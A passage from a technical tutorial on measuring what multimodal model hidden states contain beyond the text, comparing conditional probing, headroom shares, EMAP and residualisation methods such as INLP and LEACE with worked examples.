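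$$H_V(y \mid x) = \min_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(y \mid x)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which the input reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_V(x \to y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the best prediction without any input. For a balanced true-or-false label, this loss is 1 bit, so the usable information lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Hewitt and colleagues took this concept from earlier work and extended it to several inputs. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Mutual information would be a poor choice for probing because an encrypted document has as much of it with its topic as the readable version does, although no linear probe could find the topic. No layer of a network can hold more information about an image than the pixels do, but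 a layer can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use, and usable information measures this.

The researcher estimates the remaining uncertainty from the trained probe's log loss on held-back items. Overconfident probes distort this estimate. A probe that is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.34 bits, worse than the 1 bit from answering "50%" every time. Its estimated usable information would be −0.34 bits. A researcher who plans to report results in bits should therefore tune the penalty on the probe's weights for log loss rather than accuracy.

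### Subtraction and conditional probing

Let *t* be the text features of an item and *h* its hidden state. The two comparisons are

$$\text{subtraction} = I_V(h \to y) - I_V(t \to y)$$

$$\text{conditional probing} = I_V(h \to y \mid t) = H_V(y \mid t) - H_V(y \mid t, h)$$

To estimate the last term, Hewitt and colleagues join the two vectors end to end and train one probe on the result. They train the comparison probe on the text features followed by zeros, which amounts to training it on the text features alone.

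Suppose a text cue points to the correct value of a balanced label 70% of the time, and a cue in the hidden state does so 80% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label. On its own, the text cue carries 0.119 bits of information about the label, and the hidden-state cue carries 0.278 bits. The table shows what a probe can infer from both.

| The two cues | Share of items | Probability that the hidden-state cue is right | Remaining uncertainty |
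|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 62% | 0.903 | 0.459 bits |
| Disagree | 38% | 0.632 | 0.949 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.645 bits, so the two cues together carry 0.355 bits. A linear probe can reach this value with a weighted sum of the cues. The hidden state's contribution is 0.278 − 0.119 = 0.159 bits under subtraction and 0.355 − 0.119 = 0.236 bits under conditional probing.

The difference doesn't show up in accuracy. When the cues disagree, the best guess is still to follow the hidden-state cue, so the text cue changes the probe's confidence but never its answer. The probe is right 80% of the time with or without the text cue, and both methods measure a 10-point gain from the hidden state.

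The gap of 0.077 bits is what the text cue adds to a probe that already has the hidden state. The same holds in general:

$$\text{conditional probing} - \text{subtraction} = H_V(y \mid h) - H_V(y \mid t, h)$$

Subtracting text-only accuracy from hidden-state accuracy penalises a hidden state for lacking information that the text features have. Conditional probing avoids this by measuring how much a probe on the text features improves when it is also given the hidden state. For the best linear probes this improvement can't be negative, because a probe can ignore the hidden state by giving it zero weight. Estimates from limited data can still come out slightly negative.

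Hewitt and colleagues wanted to remove this penalty to help explain an earlier finding that deeper layers of language models yield less information about a word's part of speech. Most words, such as "table", are usually the same part of speech, so a probe can be less accurate on a deeper layer simply because the word's identity is harder to extract there. They therefore used the model's input layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, as the baseline. They applied both methods with linear probes to ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its input layer. The results below are in bits.

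| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Information about part of speech dropped by 0.04 bits between the layers when measured by subtraction, and by half as much when measured by conditional probing. The two methods differed more in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model. Subtraction suggested that later layers lose this information, but conditional probing showed that the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

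In a multimodal model, the two methods should give similar results at the last token of the prompt, as long as the hidden state there retains the relevant wording in a form a linear probe can use. They can differ widely at the last vision token, which has no access to a question that comes after the image. Subtraction would then compare a probe that has only the image with one that has only the text, and the result could be negative even if the image supplies information the text lacks.

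Conditional probing is as vulnerable as subtraction to a weak text baseline. Joining the vectors also makes the probe larger and easier to overfit, so its regularisation penalty needs separate tuning.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Neither method accounts for how much gain was possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes dividing the gain by the largest gain the data allow. For numerical targets, the scores are *R*², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

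The floor is the highest *R*² that any predictor could reach from restricted information *O*, such as the text. The ceiling is the highest *R*² that any predictor could reach from the full input *I*:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The headroom is the difference between them. A probe with a score of *R*² on the hidden states recovers the following share of it:

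$$U = \frac{R_h^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of *R*². In the two-cue example, the floor is 70% and the probe reaches 80%. If the full input determines the label, the ceiling is 100% and the probe recovers a third of the headroom. In bits, the share is 18% with subtraction or 27% with conditional probing, so a reported share is meaningful only if its scale is given.

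Garg tested the idea on a task where the exact floor and ceiling are known. Meta-analysis is the statistical practice of combining many studies of the same effect into one estimate. Garg trained small transformers to do this for 32 simulated studies at a time. Each study came with a reported effect and a sampling variance, which measures how noisy that report is. The true effects also varied between studies, by an amount called the heterogeneity, which the model did not receive. The correct weight for study *i* depends on both:

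$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here *σ*² is the study's sampling variance and *τ*² is the heterogeneity. A probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight from the hidden states. The restricted information was the sampling variances. The full input also included the reported effects, whose spread gives some information about the heterogeneity.

On data like those used in training, the probe for the largest model scored 0.64. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the score fell to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score doesn't show that the model failed to extract the heterogeneity. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading. With linear probes throughout, its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear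 probes fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

The model's prediction error rose twelvefold even though the share stayed stable. Part of this increase was unavoidable with noisier data, but the error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a reference method given the true heterogeneity. The model's estimates got worse even though its hidden states still contained most of the available information about the weights.

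In a visual dataset, the text-only baseline rises if the wording gives the label away, and the highest achievable accuracy falls if the clips are too dark or too short to show the relevant detail. Either problem would leave a probe with a small margin over the baseline, however good the model is.

Garg also calculated floors for published probes on language models, using only short runs of letters or words from the input. For Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, the floor used a record of who had placed each disc and ignored the colour changes that occur when an opponent surrounds a disc. The table uses a ceiling of 1 in every row, and Garg computed the shares from unrounded scores.

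| What the probe predicts | Scale | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | *R*² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | *R*² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
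| User's level of education | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The last two rows show the main danger of dividing by headroom. The probes are within two points of their floors, and both scores lie inside the floors' 95% confidence intervals. Dividing by a headroom of only a few points turns these small differences into shares of +0.27 and −0.24. Garg therefore compares the raw scores in such cases.

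Underestimating the floor or the ceiling inflates a positive share, whereas assuming a ceiling of 1 can only reduce it. For visual questions, a researcher could estimate the ceiling from how often people given both the question and the clip agree with the label.

In the first row, a probe on the hidden states of Llama-2-70B, which has no access to images, recovers 77% of the headroom above a floor based on spelling. The model learned where places are from its training text. If a multimodal model received a photograph along with each place name, a researcher using the same floor could wrongly attribute all of this recovery to the photograph.

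### What the image contributes alone and in combination

Even with a perfect text baseline, the information beyond the text can take two forms. Sometimes the image alone predicts the label. For example, a probe can detect whether the image shows a dog without using the question. In other cases, neither the image nor the text predicts the label alone, but the two together do.

The true-or-false label for a premise is of this kind. For example, the question about the shirt has two possible words and two possible clips, and each combination is equally common.

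| | Clip with a maroon shirt | Clip with a blue shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Question mentions a maroon shirt | true | false |
| Question mentions a blue shirt | false | true |

Knowing only the word leaves the label at 50:50, and so does knowing only the colour of the shirt in the clip, but knowing both determines the label. The text and the image each carry 0 bits about the label on their own and 1 bit together.

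No sum of a text score and an image score can reproduce this table. Suppose that each word contributes a score *a*, each clip contributes a score *b*, and a positive total means "false". The two false cells then require

$$a_{\text{maroon}} + b_{\text{blue}} > 0, \qquad a_{\text{blue}} + b_{\text{maroon}} > 0$$

so all four scores add up to more than zero. But the two true cells require

$$a_{\text{maroon}} + b_{\text{maroon}} < 0, \qquad a_{\text{blue}} + b_{\text{blue}} < 0$$

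and these contain the same four scores, which would now have to add up to less than zero. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that with one yes-or-no feature from the text and one from the image, there are 16 possible labelling rules. Sums can reproduce 14 of them. The exceptions are "the two features match" and "the two features differ".

A linear probe on text features joined to the vision encoder's output adds a text score to an image score, so it can't learn whether the premise matches the clip, even if both vectors contain the colour perfectly. The same applies to conditional probing at the last vision token. A linear probe on the final prompt token can succeed only if earlier layers have already compared the word with the clip and stored the result. For this label, a genuine gain over everything the model extracts from the text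 is therefore evidence that the model makes this comparison internally. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could make the comparison itself, so its success would be weaker evidence.

Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2020) compared probes on combined and separate inputs in an early study, *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, which contains both types of label. For three systems that turn a photograph and its caption into separate vectors, they trained linear probes and small neural networks on the caption vector, the image vector, and the two combined, either averaged or joined end to end. They then compared the best combined score with the best score from a single vector.

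When the probe was used to identify the type of object in the photograph, combining the vectors raised accuracy by 3.8 to 11.9 points. The captions already revealed a lot because people had written them to describe the photographs. For one system, a neural-network probe was 86.2% accurate with the caption alone and 91.1% accurate with both vectors. When the probe was used to estimate the number of objects, the gain was 0.9 to 2.8 points.

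In a third task, the probe had to detect whether the researchers had replaced the caption's main word with another of the same general type, for example turning "a young man holding an umbrella" into "a young mime". Judging by the reported accuracies, adding the image changed the result by between −0.7 and +1.3 points. BERT, a language model without access to the images, scored 81.6%, higher than all the combined vectors, although the researchers had also used BERT to choose the most plausible replacements.

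Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suggest that probes could recognise the altered captions from their language alone, and that the image mostly added noise. The linear probes also failed for a simpler reason. The caption and image vectors came from separate networks, so a linear probe on their combination could only add a caption score to an image score. It could not check whether the caption's "mime" was in the photograph. The small neural networks could in principle have learned to check this, but they also gained little.

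### Removing interactions from a model's predictions

Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive projection or EMAP, measures how much a trained classifier relies on combinations of text and image. It takes the classifier's scores and finds the closest approximation that is a sum of a text score and an image score. If *f(t, v)* is the classifier's score for text *t* and image *v*, and the test set has *N* pairs, the new score for pair *i* is

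$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term is the average score of the text across all images in the test set, most of which don't belong to it. The second is the average score of the image across all texts. The third is the overall average, which would otherwise count twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of text and image scores has a smaller squared error over all *N*² pairs.

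Suppose a classifier gives the four combinations of word and shirt these scores, where positive again means "false".

| | Maroon clip | Blue clip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maroon" | −2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| "Blue" | +2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four predictions are correct. The classifier compares the word with the clip, but it is also slightly more likely to label a question false if it contains "blue". EMAP leaves only this text cue, so both "maroon" questions score −0.5, both "blue" questions score +0.5, and two of the four predictions become wrong.

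Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that require combining the inputs. On artificial data where the label depended on the product of two vectors, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. The accuracy of LXMERT, a vision-and-language model, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on the rebalanced version of VQA and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another dataset of questions about images. LXMERT's reduced scores were still well above the 23.4% and 18.1% from always giving the most common answer.

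On six of seven tasks based on social media posts with both text and images, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, EMAP changed the best model's score by no more than 0.4 points. On the seventh, classifying how a tweet's image relates to its text, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0. In one sentiment task, a model that could combine text and image was 80.9% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a linear model that could only add them. After EMAP, the first model still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its 4.8-point advantage came from handling each input better on its own rather than from combining them.

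A probe's margin over a text baseline is open to the same mistake, and EMAP can help detect it. The researcher keeps the trained probe fixed, runs the multimodal model on mismatched questions and clips, and takes the probe's output before conversion to a probability as *f*. Unlike a word-count baseline, the averaged text score reflects what this probe gets from the question through the model. The method is computationally demanding, since 1,000 questions require a million runs. Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated random samples of about 500 items when the full calculation would take too much computation.

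With false premises, a random clip rarely matches the question, so most of the million pairs have a false premise. The averages then shift towards "false", and accuracy at the usual cut-off can collapse even if the text cue is still there. Comparing the two versions of a question about the same clip avoids this problem. The image term and the overall average are identical for both, so they cancel:

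$$\hat f(t, v) - \hat f(t', v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(t, v_j) - f(t', v_j)\right]$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the clip the questions are about. If it ranks the false version above the true one nearly as often as the original probe does, the probe's success comes mostly from the wording, even if the probe beats the word-count baseline by a large margin.

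## Removing the text-related part of hidden states

Residualisation changes the hidden states, whereas subtraction and conditional probing only compare scores. The researcher removes the part of each hidden state that is associated with the text features, then trains and scores an ordinary probe on the rest. If the removal is complete, the wording can no longer help the probe, so anything it still predicts must involve the image, video or sound.

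Researchers have several procedures for this, and some leave text behind or delete visual information along with it. A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show the differences:

$$h = (t + v,\; v)$$

Here *t* is a text cue and *v* is a visual cue. They are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first number mixes *t* and *v*, and the second contains only *v*. A good procedure would remove *t* and leave *v* intact.

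Real text features, such as word counts or a sentence embedding, form a vector, and the formulas below use *t* for that vector too. The formulas assume that *h* and *t* already have their training averages subtracted.

### Subtracting what the text predicts

The simplest procedure comes from ordinary regression. Suppose an economist wants to know whether schooling predicts wages beyond what age predicts. She predicts each person's schooling from their age and subtracts the prediction from the actual value to get the residual. She then regresses wages on this residual. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the slope equals the coefficient on schooling in a regression of wages on both schooling and age.

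With hidden states, the researcher finds the matrix *B* that best predicts them from the text features of the *n* training items, then subtracts the prediction:

$$B = \arg\min_{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - B t_i\rVert^2, \qquad r = h - Bt$$

In the example, the text cue predicts the first number with a slope of 1 and the second with a slope of 0. Subtracting *t* from the first number and nothing from the second leaves (*v*, *v*), which contains the visual cue but not the text cue.

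This procedure is closely related to conditional probing. If the probe is a least-squares regression too, the shares of the label's variance that the predictors explain add up exactly on the training items:

$$R^2_{t,h} = R^2_t + R^2_r$$

The residual therefore explains as much as the hidden state adds beyond the text features. With logistic probes and log loss, the two quantities are related but no longer equal.

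To compute the residual for a test item, the researcher needs that item's text features, which she can always get in probing because she has the question. The residual therefore combines the hidden state with the text, and a probe can do better on it than on the hidden state alone. Suppose the hidden state is the single number *t* + *v*, where the text cue *t* and the visual cue *v* are independent standard normal variables, and the label is whether *v* is positive. A probe on the hidden state is right 75% of the time, because the text cue acts as noise. Subtracting *t* leaves *v*, so a probe on the residual is always right.

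Subtraction can also add text information to a hidden state that had none. If chance differences in the training items produce an estimated slope of 0.05 when the true slope is 0, every test residual contains −0.05*t*.

### Residual embeddings in brain research

Neuroscientists have used the same subtraction to study how the brain processes language. In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2020) looked for brain regions that handle the combined meaning of words rather than their individual meanings. They represented context with hidden states from ELMo, an early language model that Hewitt and colleagues also probed. These states depend strongly on the most recent words, so they could predict activity even in a region that responds only to single words.

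Toneva and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to predict each of these hidden states from the fixed vectors of individual words. They then used the residual, the part the regression did not predict, to predict brain recordings. *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (2022), a survey of this field, reports that the residual predicted functional MRI activity in the anterior and posterior temporal cortex. The researchers found no clear signal in magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. The survey also describes a later use of the method, in which researchers subtract a representation of syntax and treat the remainder as semantics.

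The referees raised a problem that also applies to probes (Nature Computational Science, *Peer Review Information*, 2022). One listed several things the residual might encode, such as the sense of "play", the unstated activity in "Mary finished the book", or who did what to whom in "Mary kicked John", and asked which of these, if any, it contained. Another pointed out that nobody had tested whether the residual captured combined meaning at all. In a second letter, the editor acknowledged that a full answer might take a large experimental effort and asked the team to make this clear in the paper. A residual contains everything the regression failed to predict, which here could include combined meaning but also any property of a single word that isn't a linear function of its vector.

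The more recent *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* used residuals to rule out a different explanation. A word's embedding can predict a listener's brain activity before the listener hears the word, which could mean that the brain anticipates it. But neighbouring words have correlated embeddings, so the activity might reflect the previous word. The study therefore regressed each embedding on the one before it and kept the residual. In "You know my methods", for example, this removed from the embedding of "know" whatever the embedding of "You" could predict.

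### Projecting out a predictor's directions

Another approach runs the regression in the opposite direction. The researcher fits a matrix *W* that predicts the text features from the hidden states, usually with a ridge penalty λ. She then removes the directions that *W* uses:

$$W = \arg\min_{W}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert t_i - W h_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2\right], \qquad r = h - W^{+}Wh$$

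*W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, and *W*⁺*Wh* is the part of the hidden state *h* that lies in the directions *W* uses. Subtracting this part leaves a vector in the null space of *W*, the set of vectors that *W* maps to zero, so the trained regression makes the same prediction for every item. At test time, the procedure needs only the hidden state. Nguyen and colleagues apply it once, with sentence embeddings as the text features.

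In the example, the first number minus the second is exactly *t*, so without a penalty the regression finds the direction *w* = (1, −1). With one text feature, the projection is

$$r = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w = (t+v,\,v) - \frac{t}{2}(1,\,-1) = \left(v+\tfrac{t}{2},\; v+\tfrac{t}{2}\right)$$

Both numbers now contain half of the text cue, including the second, which had none before. Their covariance with *t* is 0.5 and their variance is 1.25, so the correlation is

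$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.45$$

The regression used the second number only to cancel the visual cue in the first. Its weights can be used to predict the text cue from the hidden state, but they don't show which numbers vary with the cue. To remove the cue, the researcher needs the covariances between the hidden state and *t*. In this example, the covariance is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second. Projecting out the direction (1, −1) disables the original predictor, but a new regression can still predict *t* from what is left.

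The weights and the covariances point in the same direction if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have equal variances. A strong ridge penalty also brings their directions closer together. With λ = 1, the regression gives the direction (2, −1), and the correlation with *t* after the projection falls from 0.45 to 0.32. This correlation approaches zero as the penalty grows. The amount of text-related information that remains therefore depends on the penalty, which researchers usually choose for other reasons.

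### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, recognised that one projection is often not enough. Their method, iterative null-space projection or INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict an unwanted attribute and projects the vectors onto its null space. It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process until no linear classifier beats the majority rate. The final vectors lie in the null space of every classifier along the way:

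$$r = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1 h, \qquad P_j = I - W_j^{+}W_j$$

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for categories such as gender, but they note that it extends directly to regression, so it can also handle continuous text features. Like a single projection, it needs only the hidden state at test time.

In the two-cue example, the second pass starts with two identical numbers, *v* + *t*/2. The best prediction of *t* weights them equally, so the new direction is (1, 1). The hidden state lies entirely along that direction, so projecting it out leaves (0, 0). INLP has removed both the text cue and the visual cue that the researcher wanted to keep.

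Real hidden states have many more dimensions, but the losses add up. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shrinks the vectors and that enough projections reduce them to zero. For a two-class attribute, each pass removes one dimension. With a 384-dimensional sentence embedding as the text features, each pass can remove up to 384, so eleven passes could remove all 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state.

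In their main test, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 35 passes. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small neural network still separated them with 85.0% accuracy, so the procedure had removed only what a linear classifier can use.

Later work showed that most of these passes were unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares the 35 passes with a single projection along the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This difference is proportional to the covariance between the vectors and the group label. The single projection prevented linear classification about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

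### Removing the association with the smallest change

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes the linear association completely in one step. Let Σ<sub>*hh*</sub> be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and Σ<sub>*ht*</sub> the matrix of covariances between hidden states and text features. The method, short for least-squares concept erasure, is

$$W = \Sigma_{ht}^{\top}\Sigma_{hh}^{-1}, \qquad r = h - \Sigma_{ht}\,(W\Sigma_{ht})^{+}\,Wh$$

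*W* is again the least-squares regression from hidden states to text features, this time without a penalty, and *Wh* is its estimate of the text features. The rest of the formula regresses the hidden states on this estimate and subtracts the result. LEACE is therefore the ordinary regression residual with the actual text features replaced by an estimate from the hidden state, so it doesn't need the text at test time.

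In the example, *W* is (1, −1), the covariances are (1, 0), and *W*Σ<sub>*ht*</sub> is 1. The estimate of the text cue is (*t* + *v*) − *v* = *t*, so

$$r = (t+v,\,v) - t\,(1,\,0) = (v,\,v)$$

Both LEACE and a single null-space projection measure the text cue along the direction (1, −1). The null-space projection then subtracts along the same direction, whereas LEACE subtracts along the vector of covariances between the hidden state's coordinates and the cue.

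The next table compares what remains in the hidden states after each procedure. The squared change is the average squared distance between the old and new hidden states. The last two columns show the best accuracy a linear probe can reach at predicting whether each cue is positive, assuming the cues are normally distributed. The majority rate is 50%.

| Procedure | What is left | Squared change | Text cue (%) | Visual cue (%) |
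|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (*t* + *v*, *v*) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regression residual | (*v*, *v*) | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Null-space projection, one pass | (*v* + *t*/2, *v* + *t*/2) | 0.5 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Null-space projection, two passes | (0, 0) | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| LEACE | (*v*, *v*) | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Setting the first number to zero | (0, *v*) | 2 | 50 | 100 |

After one null-space projection, a probe still predicts a label that depends only on the text with 64.8% accuracy. A researcher who assumed the projection had removed all the text information would wrongly attribute the 14.8 points above the majority rate to the video.

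Belrose and colleagues explain why LEACE changes the hidden states less than an ordinary orthogonal projection, using the same example with the two numbers swapped. Setting the first number to zero also removes all linear association with the text, but it discards a copy of the visual cue. LEACE instead replaces the first number with its best estimate from the second. They prove that no other linear transformation that removes the association makes a smaller average squared change to the hidden states.

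The last two rows of the table are equally good for a linear probe with no penalty on its weights, because when two projections delete the same directions, the probe can adjust its weights to make up for any other difference. The size of the change matters more when the model continues to compute with the edited hidden states. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model, and measured its prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that deleted the directions of the covariances. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

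They also repeated an earlier experiment that used INLP to test how much BERT relies on parts of speech to fill in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360 over 20 passes and still left a classifier able to identify parts of speech at better than the majority rate. The choice of method also changed the conclusion, since the largest effect on BERT was at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

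Unlike the ordinary residual, LEACE can separate the text cue from the visual cue only as well as a linear regression can estimate the text from the hidden state. If the hidden state is the single number *t* + *v*, the estimate is half of that number, and subtracting everything associated with that estimate leaves zero, so *v* is lost too. This may be a minor problem at the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state usually contains much of the question. The loss could be larger at a token that carries little text.

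The guarantee also doesn't rule out every linear classifier that could find the text. For continuous text features, it covers predictions scored by squared error. For categories, LEACE makes the average hidden state the same in each category, so a linear classifier trained on log loss learns nothing. But the hidden states can still differ between categories when their averages are equal. Suppose the hidden states have the value +1 along one direction for 90% of the questions with the word "blue" and −9 for the other 10%, with the signs reversed for questions without it. Both averages are zero, yet a cut-off at zero is right 90% of the time. Training a probe in the usual way would not find this cut-off, but a search for the best accuracy might. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which can remain above 0.5 after the averages are equal.

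### Fitting on the training folds

The researcher must fit every part of these procedures on the training folds only, including the averages, the matrices, the number of INLP passes, and, if the text features are word counts, the vocabulary and word weights. She then applies the fixed transformation to the test fold.

Fitting on all items would tie the two sides of the split together. The regression residual and LEACE both make the association between residuals and text features exactly zero across the items they were fitted to. If those include the test items, then for every text feature

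$$\sum_{\text{training}} r_i t_i = -\sum_{\text{test}} r_i t_i$$

Any chance association with the text left in the training folds therefore has the opposite sign in the test fold. A probe that learns this association will make systematic errors on the test items, and its accuracy can fall below the majority rate. Fitting on all items also makes the removal look more thorough than it would be on new data, because the transformation was also fitted to the test items. The problem gets worse as the number of text features approaches the number of items.

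### What residualised accuracy estimates

Removal is complete if the residual is statistically independent of the text. A model's hidden state depends only on its inputs, so any variation left in the residual must then come at least partly from the image, video or sound. If the label depends only on the wording, the residual carries no information about it, and no probe can be expected to beat the majority rate, which is therefore the floor for residualised accuracy. If there are twice as many true questions as false ones, the floor is 66.7%.

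The text-only baseline is the wrong floor for a residualised probe, because residualising removes the information the baseline uses. Suppose a hidden state contains a text cue and a visual cue as separate, normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.6. The label is whether the visual cue is positive.

| Predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority rate | 50.0 |
| Text cue alone | 70.5 |
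| Probe on the hidden state | 100.0 |
| Probe on the residual | 79.5 |

The probe on the residual scores 79.5%, which is 29.5 points above the majority rate. In this example, that happens to equal the original probe's margin over the text-only baseline. Comparing the residual's score with the baseline's 70.5% would give a margin of only 9 points, because this comparison subtracts the text's contribution twice, first from the hidden state and then from the score.

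Residualised accuracy can fall below the text-only baseline even when the image contributes. For example, suppose a text cue predicts a balanced label 70% of the time and an independent visual cue predicts it 65% of the time, with additive effects. After complete removal of the text, a probe on the visual cue gets 65%, which is 5 points below the text-only baseline but 15 points above the 50% floor. Conditional probing scored by accuracy would also miss the contribution, because the weaker cue never changes the combined probe's answer. Explained variance does reveal it, at 16% for the text cue, 9% for the visual cue and 25% for both.

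The table also shows that complete removal discards visual information. The visual cue fully determines the label, and the probe on the hidden state is always right, but residualisation lowers its accuracy to 79.5%. This happens because the visual cue correlates with the wording, and the regression attributes everything they share to the text. In ordinary photographs, for instance, a question about a banana usually comes with something yellow, so removing what the word "banana" predicts also removes much of the yellow that the model extracted from the image. A residualised accuracy close to the majority rate can therefore mean either that the hidden state contains little visual information about the label or that the text predicts most of the visual information it contains.

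## Where residualisation fails and how to check it

Residualised accuracy is too high if removing the text information leaves some of it behind, and too low if the removal also deletes visual information. Neither failure is detectable from the accuracy alone.

### Text features that miss part of the text

Residualisation accounts only for the text features that the researcher supplies. Any information about the wording that those features miss stays in the hidden states, where a probe can use it, and the resulting accuracy can be wrongly attributed to the clip.

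The same problem arises in ordinary regression. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33, because the ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the correlation was still significant after controlling for the ratings.

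In a probing study, the hidden state corresponds to the ice cream sales, the label to the deaths, the wording to the temperature, and the text features to the heat ratings.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. The table shows how often a standard test gives a false positive, meaning a significant result for a predictor that adds nothing beyond the control variable. The correlation shown is the control variable's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome. With a perfectly measured control, the false positive rate would be 5%.

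| Sample size | Correlation | Error rate, reliability 0.4 (%) | Error rate, reliability 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12 | 7 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48 | 16 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76 | 25 |

A larger sample gives the test more power to detect any association, including one that remains because the control for text was imperfect. A very small p-value for a residualised probe therefore does not rule out leftover text information as the explanation.

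Heat ratings contain random noise, but a sentence embedding doesn't, since the same question always gets the same vector. Its weakness is that it records some differences in wording faintly or not at all. Suppose the wording contains two independent cues, *a* and *b*, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden state contains both, but the only text feature is their sum:

$$h = (a,\,b), \qquad t = a + b, \qquad r = \left(\tfrac{a-b}{2},\; \tfrac{b-a}{2}\right)$$

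The regression residual, a null-space projection and LEACE all give this same *r*, which is uncorrelated with the text feature. Yet if the cues are normally distributed, a probe on *r* predicts whether *a* is positive with 75% accuracy, 25 points above the majority rate, without using any information from the image.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate how unreliable each measure is and correct for it. This works if the model's assumptions hold, but it is hard to say how reliably an embedding measures wording. In probing, the practical remedy is to remove more kinds of text features at once, such as word counts, character counts and embeddings, along with the score of the best text-only classifier. At a minimum, the removed features should predict the label as well as the strongest text baseline does. Nguyen and colleagues removed sentence embeddings,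 although word counts predicted their labels better.

### Text effects that are not linear

The procedures in the previous section remove only linear associations. A language model combines words nonlinearly, and it can store the result as a single number that a linear probe can easily decode.

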